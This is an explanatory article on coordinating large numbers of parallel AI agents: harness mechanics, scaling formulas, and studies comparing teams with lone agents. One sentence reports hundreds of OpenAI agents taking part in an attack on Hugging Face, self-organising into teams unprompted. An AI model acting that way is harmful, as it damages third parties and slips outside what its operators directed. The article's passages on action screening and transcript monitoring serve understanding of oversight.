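# Coordinating large numbers of AI agents acting in parallel through external tools

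## What it means to run many AI agents at once

An AI agent is a running copy of a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results. A language model alone only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, starts the agent, passes it messages and carries out the tool calls in its output. Since 2025, companies and researchers have run agents in growing numbers, from a handful in windows on one programmer's screen to tens of thousands on a company's internal platform. They do this partly because a single agent does one thing at a time. It is also partly because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account, and a large job soon exceeds that limit.

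### One agent, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The harness puts together the agent's context, a text containing the instruction, a description of the available tools and perhaps some notes from earlier work. The model reads the context and writes a continuation that includes a tool call, in this case a request to open the file named in the test. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model reads the longer text and writes a request to change a line and rerun the test. The test fails with a different message, the harness adds that message too, and the model tries another change. When the test passes, the model writes a closing answer with no tool call, and the harness stops the loop.

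Each round uses tokens, the units of text (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) that providers use to measure and price a model's work. Agents read far more than they write because in every round they reread their context, which is everything that has accumulated so far. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports 2 billion tokens read and 140 million written, a ratio of about fourteen to one. Context size is also limited. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, put the limit at around 1,000,000 tokens for most models in March 2026 and noted that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. Much of the value of a second agent is that it starts with an empty context.

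The agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a mistake does little harm. An effector is anything the agent can use to change the world, such as a software interface, an email account, a laboratory instrument or a robot. What an agent can do, and what it can break, depends more on its effectors than on the wording of its instructions.

A message to another agent is also a tool call. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lists the tool for sending messages alongside those for reading files and searching the web. The message enters the recipient's context at the start of its next turn and never interrupts work in progress. Mechanically, then, a team of agents is a set of loops that can write into one another's contexts or into files the others will read.

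### Jobs, attempts and teams

People use "many agents" for arrangements that have little in common. The simplest is a set of independent jobs. In November 2025, Willison had six agents working under the same instruction on six different software projects. None of them needed anything from the others, and if one had failed, only its project would have missed the upgrade. Such jobs require no coordination. How many can run at once depends on the machines, the provider's rate limit (the largest number of requests it accepts in a given time) and the patience of whoever reads the results.

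In independent attempts, several agents receive the same task and cannot see each other's work, and the operator keeps one result. This is useful only if there is a reliable way to tell the good result from the bad ones. Otherwise, the operator has to read every attempt.

A team consists of agents that work on one task and can see or message each other. In the Avalon-M1 harness, one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Carlini's agents had no manager and no messages. They shared only a store of code and small text files that they used to mark tasks as taken, but they were still a team because each agent had to build on whatever the others had just changed. The same budget can often be used for either a team or a set of independent attempts. When Zarov and colleagues compared their nine-agent teams with eight separate attempts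 and a selector, average scores were similar, but they calculated that the team finished in little more than half the time.

Large operations mix these arrangements. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes teams of agents that worked separately on different versions of the problem, with each agent able to communicate only within its own team. Staff later used another OpenAI tool to carry useful ideas between teams. The operator doesn't always decide the arrangement. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to the newsletter Understanding AI, they organised themselves into teams without being prompted to.

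### Counting them

Carlini's project ran 16 agents at a time and nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, because the harness opened a new session whenever one ended. Either number could accurately be reported as the project's size. The number running at once determines how many sandboxes the operator needs, how much load the agents put on a shared service, and how much can happen while a supervisor isn't watching. The total number of sessions is a better guide to the cost and to how much work somebody has to check.

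Published figures often leave unclear whether they count the agents running at once or the total over a period. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, over twelve weeks between August and November 2026. The number active on any one day may have been much smaller. Cumulative hours can also mislead, because they add together time that agents spent working in parallel. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that spent 800 cumulative hours on a problem in AI safety research, sharing findings through a forum. If all nine ran throughout, the work took less than four days. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, at a computing cost of about $18,000,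 while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The humans worked far fewer hours, so the comparison favours the agents.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has reported two very different numbers. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on one project, a web browser. (Willison titled his later conversation with Lin "a browser built by thousands of parallel agents", but the table below uses the figure in Lin's own account.) A few months before Lin's account, the company had written about hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes for training a model. This is the largest number in the table, but Cursor did not describe those sandboxes as agents working together on one job.

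Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents covers all the agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company's September 2026 snapshot of its own operations. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both repeat it, but neither report describes the agents as a single team. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* covers a much smaller test, in which 50 agents shared one goal in a video game for three hours.

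| Date | Case | Number | Kind of group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Cursor, training its Composer model | Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once | Training runs, not one team | Willison, quoting Cursor |
| November 2025 | Upgrades to six software projects | 6 at once | Independent jobs | Willison |
| January 2026 | Cursor, web browser | Hundreds at once | Team of planners and workers | Lin |
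| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model | Up to 100 sub-agents | One agent directing others | Willison, quoting the announcement |
| February 2026 | C compiler | 16 at once, nearly 2,000 sessions in total | Team without a manager | Carlini |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, safety research | 9 in parallel | Team with a shared forum | The Next Web |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, internal platform | About 30,000 at once | All work on the platform, not one team | Mint; Soni |
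| August–November 2026 | alphaXiv | Nearly 1,000 over twelve weeks | Research community from 35 laboratories | iXBT |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Euler equations | Nearly 100 | Team | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 at once | Team, one of several groups | OpenAI |
| Late 2026 | Minecraft colony | 50 at once | Team | Tom's Hardware |

OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents is the largest in the table whose members worked on one problem and could communicate. Most of the table's numbers come from the organisations that ran the agents, several of which also sell them. The numbers are best read as orders of magnitude, and OpenAI itself writes "on the order of". The figure of 100 for Kimi K2.5 is even weaker evidence because it is the product's stated maximum, not a count from a particular run.

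### Before language models

Dividing work among programs that each see only part of the whole is a much older problem than coordinating AI agents. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published "The Contract Net Protocol", a scheme for a network of machines that do not know in advance which of them is free or suited to a task. A machine with work to hand out becomes the manager of that task and broadcasts an announcement with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle machines compare announcements and bid for the work that suits them best, and the manager chooses a bid and awards the contract. The winner may split its task and announce the pieces in turn, so a machine can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another. Groups of language-model agents mostly skip the auction. An agent takes the next task from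 a list, or a planner (an agent that splits up a goal and hands out the parts) assigns it. This is reasonable because a bid conveys how bidders differ, such as where a sensor stands and what it can detect, and copies of one model differ only in their contexts. A bid could still be useful for showing that an agent has just read the relevant files.

Other early work supplied the idea of a shared store. In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s, separate modules for syllables, words and phrases posted their guesses on a common "blackboard" and built on one another's entries. Present-day teams of agents use message boards and code stores in much the same way. In the 1990s researchers designed formal languages for messages between agents, such as KQML, and had to define each type of message beforehand. Later work turned to agents that learn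 together by trial and error, which raised the problem of credit assignment, or working out which agent contributed what to a shared result. Language models read ordinary prose, so they do not need a fixed set of message types, but this did not automatically make them cooperate. In interviews summarised by Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that messages from other agents disrupted the work of earlier models, which had learnt to reason alone.

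### From a model's text to an effect in the world

Several things have to happen before an agent's text changes anything. Computers generate the tokens. The harness picks out the tool call and passes it to an effector, which edits a file, starts an experiment or moves a robot's arm. The outside process runs at its own speed, and its result comes back into the context. Then a person or a program has to check the work, and a person has to put it to use. The slowest stage limits how much the whole group can deliver. Suppose 1,000 agents each finish one software change an hour, but the test machines can handle only 300 changes an hour and the reviewers can read only 40. The group delivers 40 reviewed changes an hour, and adding another 1,000 agents would lengthen the queue without increasing that output.

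Computing capacity is the first bottleneck. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens while working on its whole list of mathematical problems. Willison calculated that this output would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI used an unreleased model and its own machines, so the figure is a guide to what an outsider would pay for a run of that size, not what OpenAI spent.

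Coordination takes time and tokens from every stage of the chain, because an agent is not doing the task while it reads and answers messages. In the Minecraft colony, four agents spent eleven minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

Tools become a bottleneck when many agents share the same few. A rate limit that one agent would never hit can stop a thousand, and a fault in a shared tool affects every agent using it at once. When the same testers set ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in another Minecraft game, a bug prevented players from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds with each other, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. A human operator who read only the Claude agents' reports might have concluded the same.

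Adding agents does not make an individual experiment finish sooner. A cell culture grows at the same rate no matter how many agents are waiting for it, and even in AI research, as Understanding AI points out, agents have to wait for their experiments to finish. Running experiments in parallel helps when they are independent, but the extra agents have nothing to do when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

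Checking results can take a substantial share of the time even when a computer can verify them. The Navier–Stokes agents reached their result after about 88 hours, and it took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Few kinds of work can be checked this way. On alphaXiv, the agents reviewed one another's papers and reran the experiments, but people still had to go through the output to decide which results deserved attention. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

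Human attention runs short whether people run a few agents or very many. Willison, who was running a few, wrote in February 2026 that he had lost an entire feature and could not remember which copy of the project or which cloud machine held it. At Anthropic, software screens agents' actions before they take effect, and it made more than a billion of these decisions in August 2026, according to Mint. A separate system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

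## Estimating what more agents will add

Splitting a job among several agents takes extra time because someone, often another agent, has to write separate instructions and later combine the results. Suppose this overhead is six minutes for a job shared equally among four agents. A job that would take one agent an hour then takes 21 minutes, 15 of work and 6 of overhead. A five-minute job takes more than seven minutes, so one agent would finish it sooner alone. The break-even point is eight minutes. In general, if one agent needs time T for the job and splitting it adds time h, n agents finish sooner only when T is larger than hn/(n − 1).

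The time saved therefore grows with the length of the job. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts for this reason that the move towards teams will continue as agents' tasks get longer. But the job must also be easy to divide. Tracing a fault through a program is hard to share because each test depends on the last. A search for an obscure fact divides easily because each agent can look in a different place and only one has to succeed. Some jobs are worth splitting even when this saves no time, because the material wouldn't fit in one agent's context.

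The main drawback of using more agents to finish faster is higher token use. Five agents that each read the same 50,000-token specification use 250,000 tokens before they start work, and they use more when they read each other's messages. If nobody needs the answer until the next morning, it may be better to run one agent overnight.

### The part that agents cannot share

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about processors that applies just as well to agents. Call the time one agent needs for the whole job 1. A share s of the work has to happen in sequence, whoever does it, and n agents divide the rest evenly. The sequential part still takes s and the rest takes (1 − s)/n. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

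speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 agents need 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 of the original time, which makes them 16.8 times as fast as one. Adding agents shrinks only the second term, so no number of agents can be more than 1/0.05 = 20 times as fast. A job that takes one agent 100 hours includes five hours of sequential work that more agents can't shorten. With 100 agents the job takes just under six hours, and another 900 agents would save about 50 minutes.

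For agents, the sequential part typically includes planning before tasks can be assigned, a test that can run only on the assembled whole, and a person's approval. Shortening these steps often increases speed more than adding agents does. If the operator in the example reduced the sequential share from 5% to 2%, the same 100 agents would be 33.6 times as fast as one, instead of 16.8 times. With the share still at 5%, 1,000 agents would be only 19.6 times as fast.

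Amdahl's formula overestimates the speed-up from adding agents because it leaves out the time they spend coordinating. Suppose each agent spends 0.1% of the original job's length reading messages from each teammate. The job then takes 0.05 + 0.95/n + 0.001(n − 1) of its original time. The speed-up peaks at 9.0 with 31 agents and falls to 6.3 with 100, so adding the last 69 agents makes the job slower. The 0.1% figure is invented, but any overhead that rises with the number of teammates produces a peak, which is one reason to break a large group into small teams.

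### Diminishing returns as an exponent

Economists who study research usually model the effect of adding scientists with a power law, in which the rate of progress is proportional to n^λ. Here n is the number of people working, and λ, the parallel exponent, is normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of people doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0, extra people add nothing. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and get in each other's way.

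The exponent λ determines both the speedup and the total agent-hours. At λ = 0.5, 100 agents work 10 times as fast as one and use 10 times as many agent-hours. At λ = 0.7, they work 25 times as fast as one and use about four times as many agent-hours.

| Agents | Speed-up if 5% is sequential | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
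| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | just under 20 | 100 | 631 |

The two formulas give similar answers around 100 agents and very different ones at 10,000, because the power law has no ceiling. This makes it risky to extrapolate from small trials. Someone who ran the job that has a 5% sequential share with ten agents would measure a speed-up of 6.9 and calculate a λ of 0.84. For 1,000 agents, that exponent predicts a speed-up of more than 300, but the true figure is under 20. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related objection to economic models of automated research. Forecasters need to know how fast technology improves our ability to use a lot of research effort at once, as well as how fast it increases the supply of that effort.

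According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He said this was very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. λ can be estimated by comparing how long different numbers of agents take to reach the same result. If one agent takes T₁ and n agents take Tₙ, then λ = ln(T₁/Tₙ)/ln n. For example, if ten agents finish in a quarter of the time one agent needs, λ is 0.60.

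An operator can do the same with a sample of the real work, preferably at two or three group sizes, because a λ that falls as the group grows is a sign of a ceiling. Ord's range is also wider than it looks, since its two ends give estimates that differ by a factor of two and a half for 100 agents and more than six for 10,000.

### What the tests found

*Scaling Large-Language-Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian et al., 2024) was the first well-known attempt at a general rule for language models. Qian and colleagues connected up to about a thousand agents in networks along which they passed and revised one another's solutions. As the number of agents rose, quality followed an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off, which they called a "collaborative scaling law". The law is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the quality of the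 answers and not the speed, and because the models were far weaker than today's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report published with the model in May, gives final scores separately from time. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web, a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens answered 84.3% correctly. A team of five agents, each with a limit of 1 million, answered 85.4% correctly. All five saw the whole question and had the same tools, and one led the team and submitted the answer. A third arrangement scored highest, at 88.5%, using a planner that could only start workers and wait for all of them to return.

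With 1,266 questions, chance alone moves each score by about a percentage point, so the five-agent team's 1.1-point lead is weak evidence of a real improvement. The planner's 4.2-point lead is probably real, but Anthropic gave the planner an unlimited token budget, so the improvement may come as much from extra computation as from dividing the work.

Time changed much more than score. On average, the five-agent team needed 20% of the single agent's time. That fivefold speedup, which would mean a λ of 1 and no loss at all, overstates the gain from adding agents. Each member of the team had to stop at 1 million tokens, while the single agent could continue to 10 million, so part of the time saved on the hardest questions may have come from the lower cap. Averages also give great weight to the few questions that take longest.

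Anthropic's breakdown by difficulty is more informative. It ranked the questions by how often ten earlier model variants had answered them correctly. On questions that every variant had answered correctly, the team was no faster than one agent, presumably because coordinating took as much time as working in parallel saved. On questions that the variants had failed more than half the time, the median speed-up was about threefold, which for five agents is a λ of 0.68.

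The other test, ProgramBench, is closer to ordinary engineering. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a working copy from scratch, in any language. Anthropic used 166 such programs and scored the unfinished work after every 100,000 tokens to plot each arrangement's progress over time. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, a λ of 0.54. The curves then flattened, and by the end the team and the single agent had about the same score. A lead agent that started its own workers and kept working alongside them fell between the two.

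In both tests, the teams used more tokens to reach the same score. Anthropic calculated the times by dividing each agent's tokens by a fixed processing speed and adding the time its tools took. This allows a fair comparison between arrangements but leaves out time spent waiting for machines, so a customer whose five agents compete for a busy service could benefit less.

Both values of λ fall inside Ord's range, although they come from a different company's model and from very small teams. In the Avalon-M1 result of Zarov and colleagues, teams of up to nine agents took about a third of the time to reach scores similar to those of one agent given as many tokens, which gives a λ of roughly 0.5. Agreement among three small tests is weak grounds for a forecast about thousands of agents, but it does make a λ of 0.9 look unlikely for present-day teams on this kind of work.

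Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, with up to 100 agents. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came between one agent and ten, and that the gains after that were much smaller. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. An operator therefore has a reason to pay for 100 agents if the best answer is needed within two hours, but could run ten if it can wait until the evening.

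### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. About 10,000 agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. If all of them were busy throughout, they did about 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years of continuous work.

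OpenAI's staff did some of the coordinating by carrying ideas between the separate groups. The figure of 10,000 covers only the group that produced the final proof, so it understates both the effort and the guidance behind the result.

As of October 2026, the proof has passed its check in Lean. That leaves very little room for an error in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement checked in Lean matches the original problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, considers one only after publication and at least two years of scrutiny, so its verdict can't come before the autumn of 2028.

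Noam Brown of OpenAI told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because runs of that size are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the unreleased model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

Ord's range allows a rough check on the first of these remarks. With a tenth as many agents, the work would take 10^λ times as long, which is between 3.2 and 5.0 times. A thousand agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and a single agent between one year and a little over six. This calculation applies an estimate for one model to another, at a size where nobody has measured λ, and assumes that a lone agent could work coherently for years. But it shows how Brown could be right about the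 thousand agents and OpenAI could still have had good reason to use ten thousand.

The 10% is harder to interpret. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would presumably have failed, and so would a single copy of the strong model with only 88 hours. When the strong model and the large number of copies are both necessary, there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. Brown's remark is still some evidence, because he works on multi-agent systems and has no obvious reason to play them down, though his employer sells the model.

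### New capability or the same result sooner

Brown's remark could mean, as Understanding AI suggests, that a single copy of the model would eventually have found the proof. If that is true in general, using a group of agents is a way to get the same result sooner. If it is false, a team can solve some problems that no single agent can, and testing one agent could badly underestimate what the same model can do in a group.

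The best evidence for the second possibility is a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. They compared individual agents with several arrangements of cooperating agents. Understanding AI reports that the teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, even when the individual agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. The teams helped most on long tasks in which an agent can check its progress.

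One task is weak evidence for a general claim, and a simpler explanation still has to be ruled out. An agent that works alone for a long time may lose track as its context fills, whereas each member of a team starts with an empty one. If the gain comes from clean contexts rather than from working at the same time, a series of single agents, each starting afresh from the last one's notes, should finish the task too. If that series also failed, it would be much stronger evidence that the agents need to work at the same time.

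Other results suggest that most of the improvement in score comes from more computation. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as a whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage. The remaining fifth is large enough to matter, but too small to support claims of a new kind of capability.

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that returns from adding agents diminish very steeply. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but doubts that they solve harder problems. He thinks this matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents; with an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold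 increase in agents adds the same number of points, and if they are worse than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams fits one of these last two cases. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments grew only 1.6-fold.

Naam is criticising models that assume far larger gains. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research organisation Forethought, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which is a λ of 1. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is an exponent of 1.38. If that exponent applied to the number of agents, 100 of them would make progress about 570 times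 as fast as one. However, "effective" labour may include better researchers as well as more of them, so the exponent may not reflect numbers alone. As Naam points out, both exponents are assumptions, and neither comes from measuring teams of agents.

The exponent λ helps determine whether progress speeds up or slows down as AI software improves. Let A be the quality of the software, and suppose its growth rate is proportional to n^λ/A^β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many agents, so the number of agents, n, rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which means progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With a λ of 1.38, progress accelerates for any β below 1.38, but with a λ of 0.5, β must be below 0.5. If the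 returns to extra agents are only logarithmic, any β above zero eventually slows progress, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of A.

The logic is sound, but Naam's evidence measures how high a team scores, while Ord's λ measures how fast it works. Most benchmark scores can't go above 100%. Once a single agent gets 84% on BrowseComp, a million agents could add at most 16 points, and their curve would look flat however useful they were. On ProgramBench, someone comparing only the final scores would conclude that the second and third agents had contributed nothing, although the team reached 0.6 in little more than half the time. The right measure for self-improvement depends on what AI research is like. If it consists mainly of trying out many ideas, speed matters most and λ belongs in the formula. If it depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, as Naam expects, a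 group that finishes routine work sooner may not reach the next breakthrough any sooner.

The low figures may reflect today's teams more than teams in general. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past leaps in intelligence came from new social groupings rather than better individual minds, and that a century of research on team size, hierarchy and disagreement has had almost no influence on AI reasoning. The historical analogy supplies no exponent and seems hard to test. The point about neglected research is stronger, because the published curves cover only the few arrangements people have tried. Better training could also raise λ. Naam grants that the data are thin and that he may have to revise his conclusion.

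AI companies are running a version of the experiment in their own work. Anthropic had its 30,000 agents at work in August 2026, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the following month, states that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research any time soon, though he hasn't ruled out a threefold one. Amdahl's formula makes such modest numbers less surprising. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly, the laboratory would be twice as fast, and for a threefold speed-up they would have to do two thirds of the work instantly.

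## Dividing a fixed number of agents into teams

Suppose an operator can run 100 agents for twelve hours on one task and has a verifier, a program that scores any proposed solution. The agents could all work alone, and the operator would keep the best of 100 results. They could form one team of 100. Or they could form ten teams of ten that never see each other's work, and the operator would keep the best team's result. All three options use 1,200 agent-hours and finish at the same time, but they differ in the quality of the best answer. λ and Amdahl's law concern speed, so the operator can't use them to choose between the options.

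### What the best of N attempts is worth

Best-of-N means running N independent attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. If single attempts have a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ (roughly, the typical distance from the mean), and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best one is

μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one attempt there is nothing to choose from, so a(1) is 0. a(10) is 1.54, a(100) is 2.51 and a(1,000) is 3.24, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

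The growth is slow because the largest of N draws lies near the value that only one draw in N exceeds. The probability that a draw from a bell curve exceeds z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). This formula shows the trend but overestimates the largest draw, giving 3.03 for N = 100. A spreadsheet's inverse normal function, applied to (N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25), comes within about 0.03 of the true value.

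In this formula, a team is an attempt that uses more agents. A hundred lone agents get the largest a(N) but have a low mean. One team of 100 gets no benefit from variation, so its expected result depends only on its mean. For ten teams of ten, a(N) is 0.97 lower than for the lone agents. If σ is the same for both, the teams do better when working together raises the mean by more than 0.97σ. For teams of ten, this threshold is 1.30σ with 20 agents in total and 0.73σ with 1,000, so having more agents favours using more of them per attempt.

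Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this on a task called Graph Node Classification, where agents write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories. A single agent had a mean score of 52.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten had a mean of 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams, which is 12.7% higher. The measured scores were 81.5 for the agents and 95.1 for the teams, a difference of about 17%.

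### Twelve tasks with 100 agents

The full study covered twelve tasks. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, for twelve hours each (six on the cybersecurity task). Each task had about 100 single-agent runs and ten or eleven teams of ten agents. Every agent had its own sandbox, and team members also shared a forum where they could post and read notes. The teams had no manager or fixed roles.

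| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson (formal proofs) | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% |
| KDA (graphics-chip program) | 7.27 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 | +40% |
| SwinMLP (graphics-chip program) | 3.58 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32% |
| Borden (tracing groundwater pollution) | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% |
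| Graph Node Classification | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% |
| Browser Exploit (cybersecurity) | 3.75 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 | +17% |
| MoE Load Balance (allocating computing work) | 0.566 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9% |
| Dabic (interpreting a gravity survey) | 9.5 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% |
| Cantilever (structural design) | 7.81 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 | +2% |
| Ad Placement (arranging rectangles) | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% |
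| Active Learning (machine learning) | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 | −2% |
| Kimi-Linear (graphics-chip program) | 0.724 | 1.334 | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% |

The teams won on ten of the twelve tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Much of that gain came from Carleson, a task in which agents fill gaps in a mathematical proof, and without it the average gain was 12%. With only ten agents, enough for one team, the average gain was 10%, or about 3% without Carleson, and the best of ten lone agents beat the average team on four tasks. The case for teams is therefore much stronger when an operator can run several of them.

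The teams lost on Kimi-Linear, where almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so teammates had little to share. The result on Active Learning is harder to explain. Its verifier scored the work only once, at the deadline, which may have made it hard for teammates to tell whose idea was better. But MoE Load Balance was scored the same way, and the teams won there.

The data on teams are limited to ten or eleven teams per task, so the score for "the best of ten teams" is practically the score of one lucky team. The comparison at 50 agents is more reliable because Wang and colleagues could average the best score over every possible choice of five teams. In that comparison, the teams won on eleven of the twelve tasks.

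The formula predicted the right winner on nine tasks, but it fails badly when scores don't follow a bell curve. On Ad Placement, some failed runs lowered the mean and inflated σ. As a result, the formula predicted that the best of 100 agents would score 107, above the maximum of 100, while the actual figure was 77.3.

Wang and colleagues tested single large teams on four tasks. Scores rose unevenly with size, then fell on all four between 64 and 100 agents, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 lone agents. But most of these sizes had only two runs per task, and some of the fall may have come from the forum, whose index listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones at the two largest sizes. Ten isn't necessarily the best team size either, since both teams of 50 on Graph Node Classification scored the full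 100 points. Small teams are more practical because they can run in batches, whereas one team of 100 on the KDA task needed 140 high-end graphics chips at once for twelve hours.

Teams had less of an advantage with a stronger model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on three of the eight tasks tested, and on one of those three their lead shrank to 2% at 100 agents. On Carleson, the lone agents led by about a point. When one agent already does well every time, teammates and extra attempts add little. An operator who measured a large gain from teams should probably measure it again after changing models.

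Teams of agents running a cheap model can sometimes replace a better model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. When each model had the budget for five Sol agents, the Qwen teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. Sol's scores were high but varied little, so running it again added little. These prices are based on machine time. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as lone agents, so teams can cost more under per-token pricing. If each member used twice as many, ten teams would cost as much as 200 lone agents. On Graph Node Classification, the predicted best score of 200 lone agents is 84.5, well below the teams' 92.1.

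### What the agents shared

Most forum posts reported what an agent had tried and the score it got, often under a tag such as WIN or FAIL. Good results spread quickly. In one team of nine working on the Borden task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying raises a team's mean score but makes its members' attempts nearly identical, while ten teams with separate forums can settle on ten different solutions.

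Sharing had no measurable effect on the smallest teams. On Graph Node Classification, teams of two scored 57.4 after six hours, while the better of two agents working separately scored 57.6. Both did better than one agent working for twelve hours, which used the same total agent time and scored 52.7, only 0.7 more than at six hours.

Long sessions may add so little because agents become cautious. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as their history grew. On a programming-contest problem, they either continued stalled runs or restarted the agents with empty contexts and only the best solution so far. Continuing improved the score by 1% to 2%, while restarting improved it by 4.5% for a single agent, 7.0% for four separate agents and 9.2% for a team of four, at little more than half the cost. With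 only three repeats of each, the differences between the three restarted groups could be due to chance. The single agent's gain suggests that some of the benefit people credit to teams comes from clean contexts.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. The managed teams scored below both the flat teams and the same number of agents working alone at every budget. On Borden, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, less than the average flat team. Workers spent time waiting for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. Because the experiment both added a manager and cut off direct contact between workers, it can't show which change lowered the scores. In the forum runs, one agent rarely became the leader without being prompted. One agent gave most of the instructions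 throughout in only five of 707 runs, and the one such team that the researchers studied closely finished fourth of ten.

### Coding teams with a lead agent

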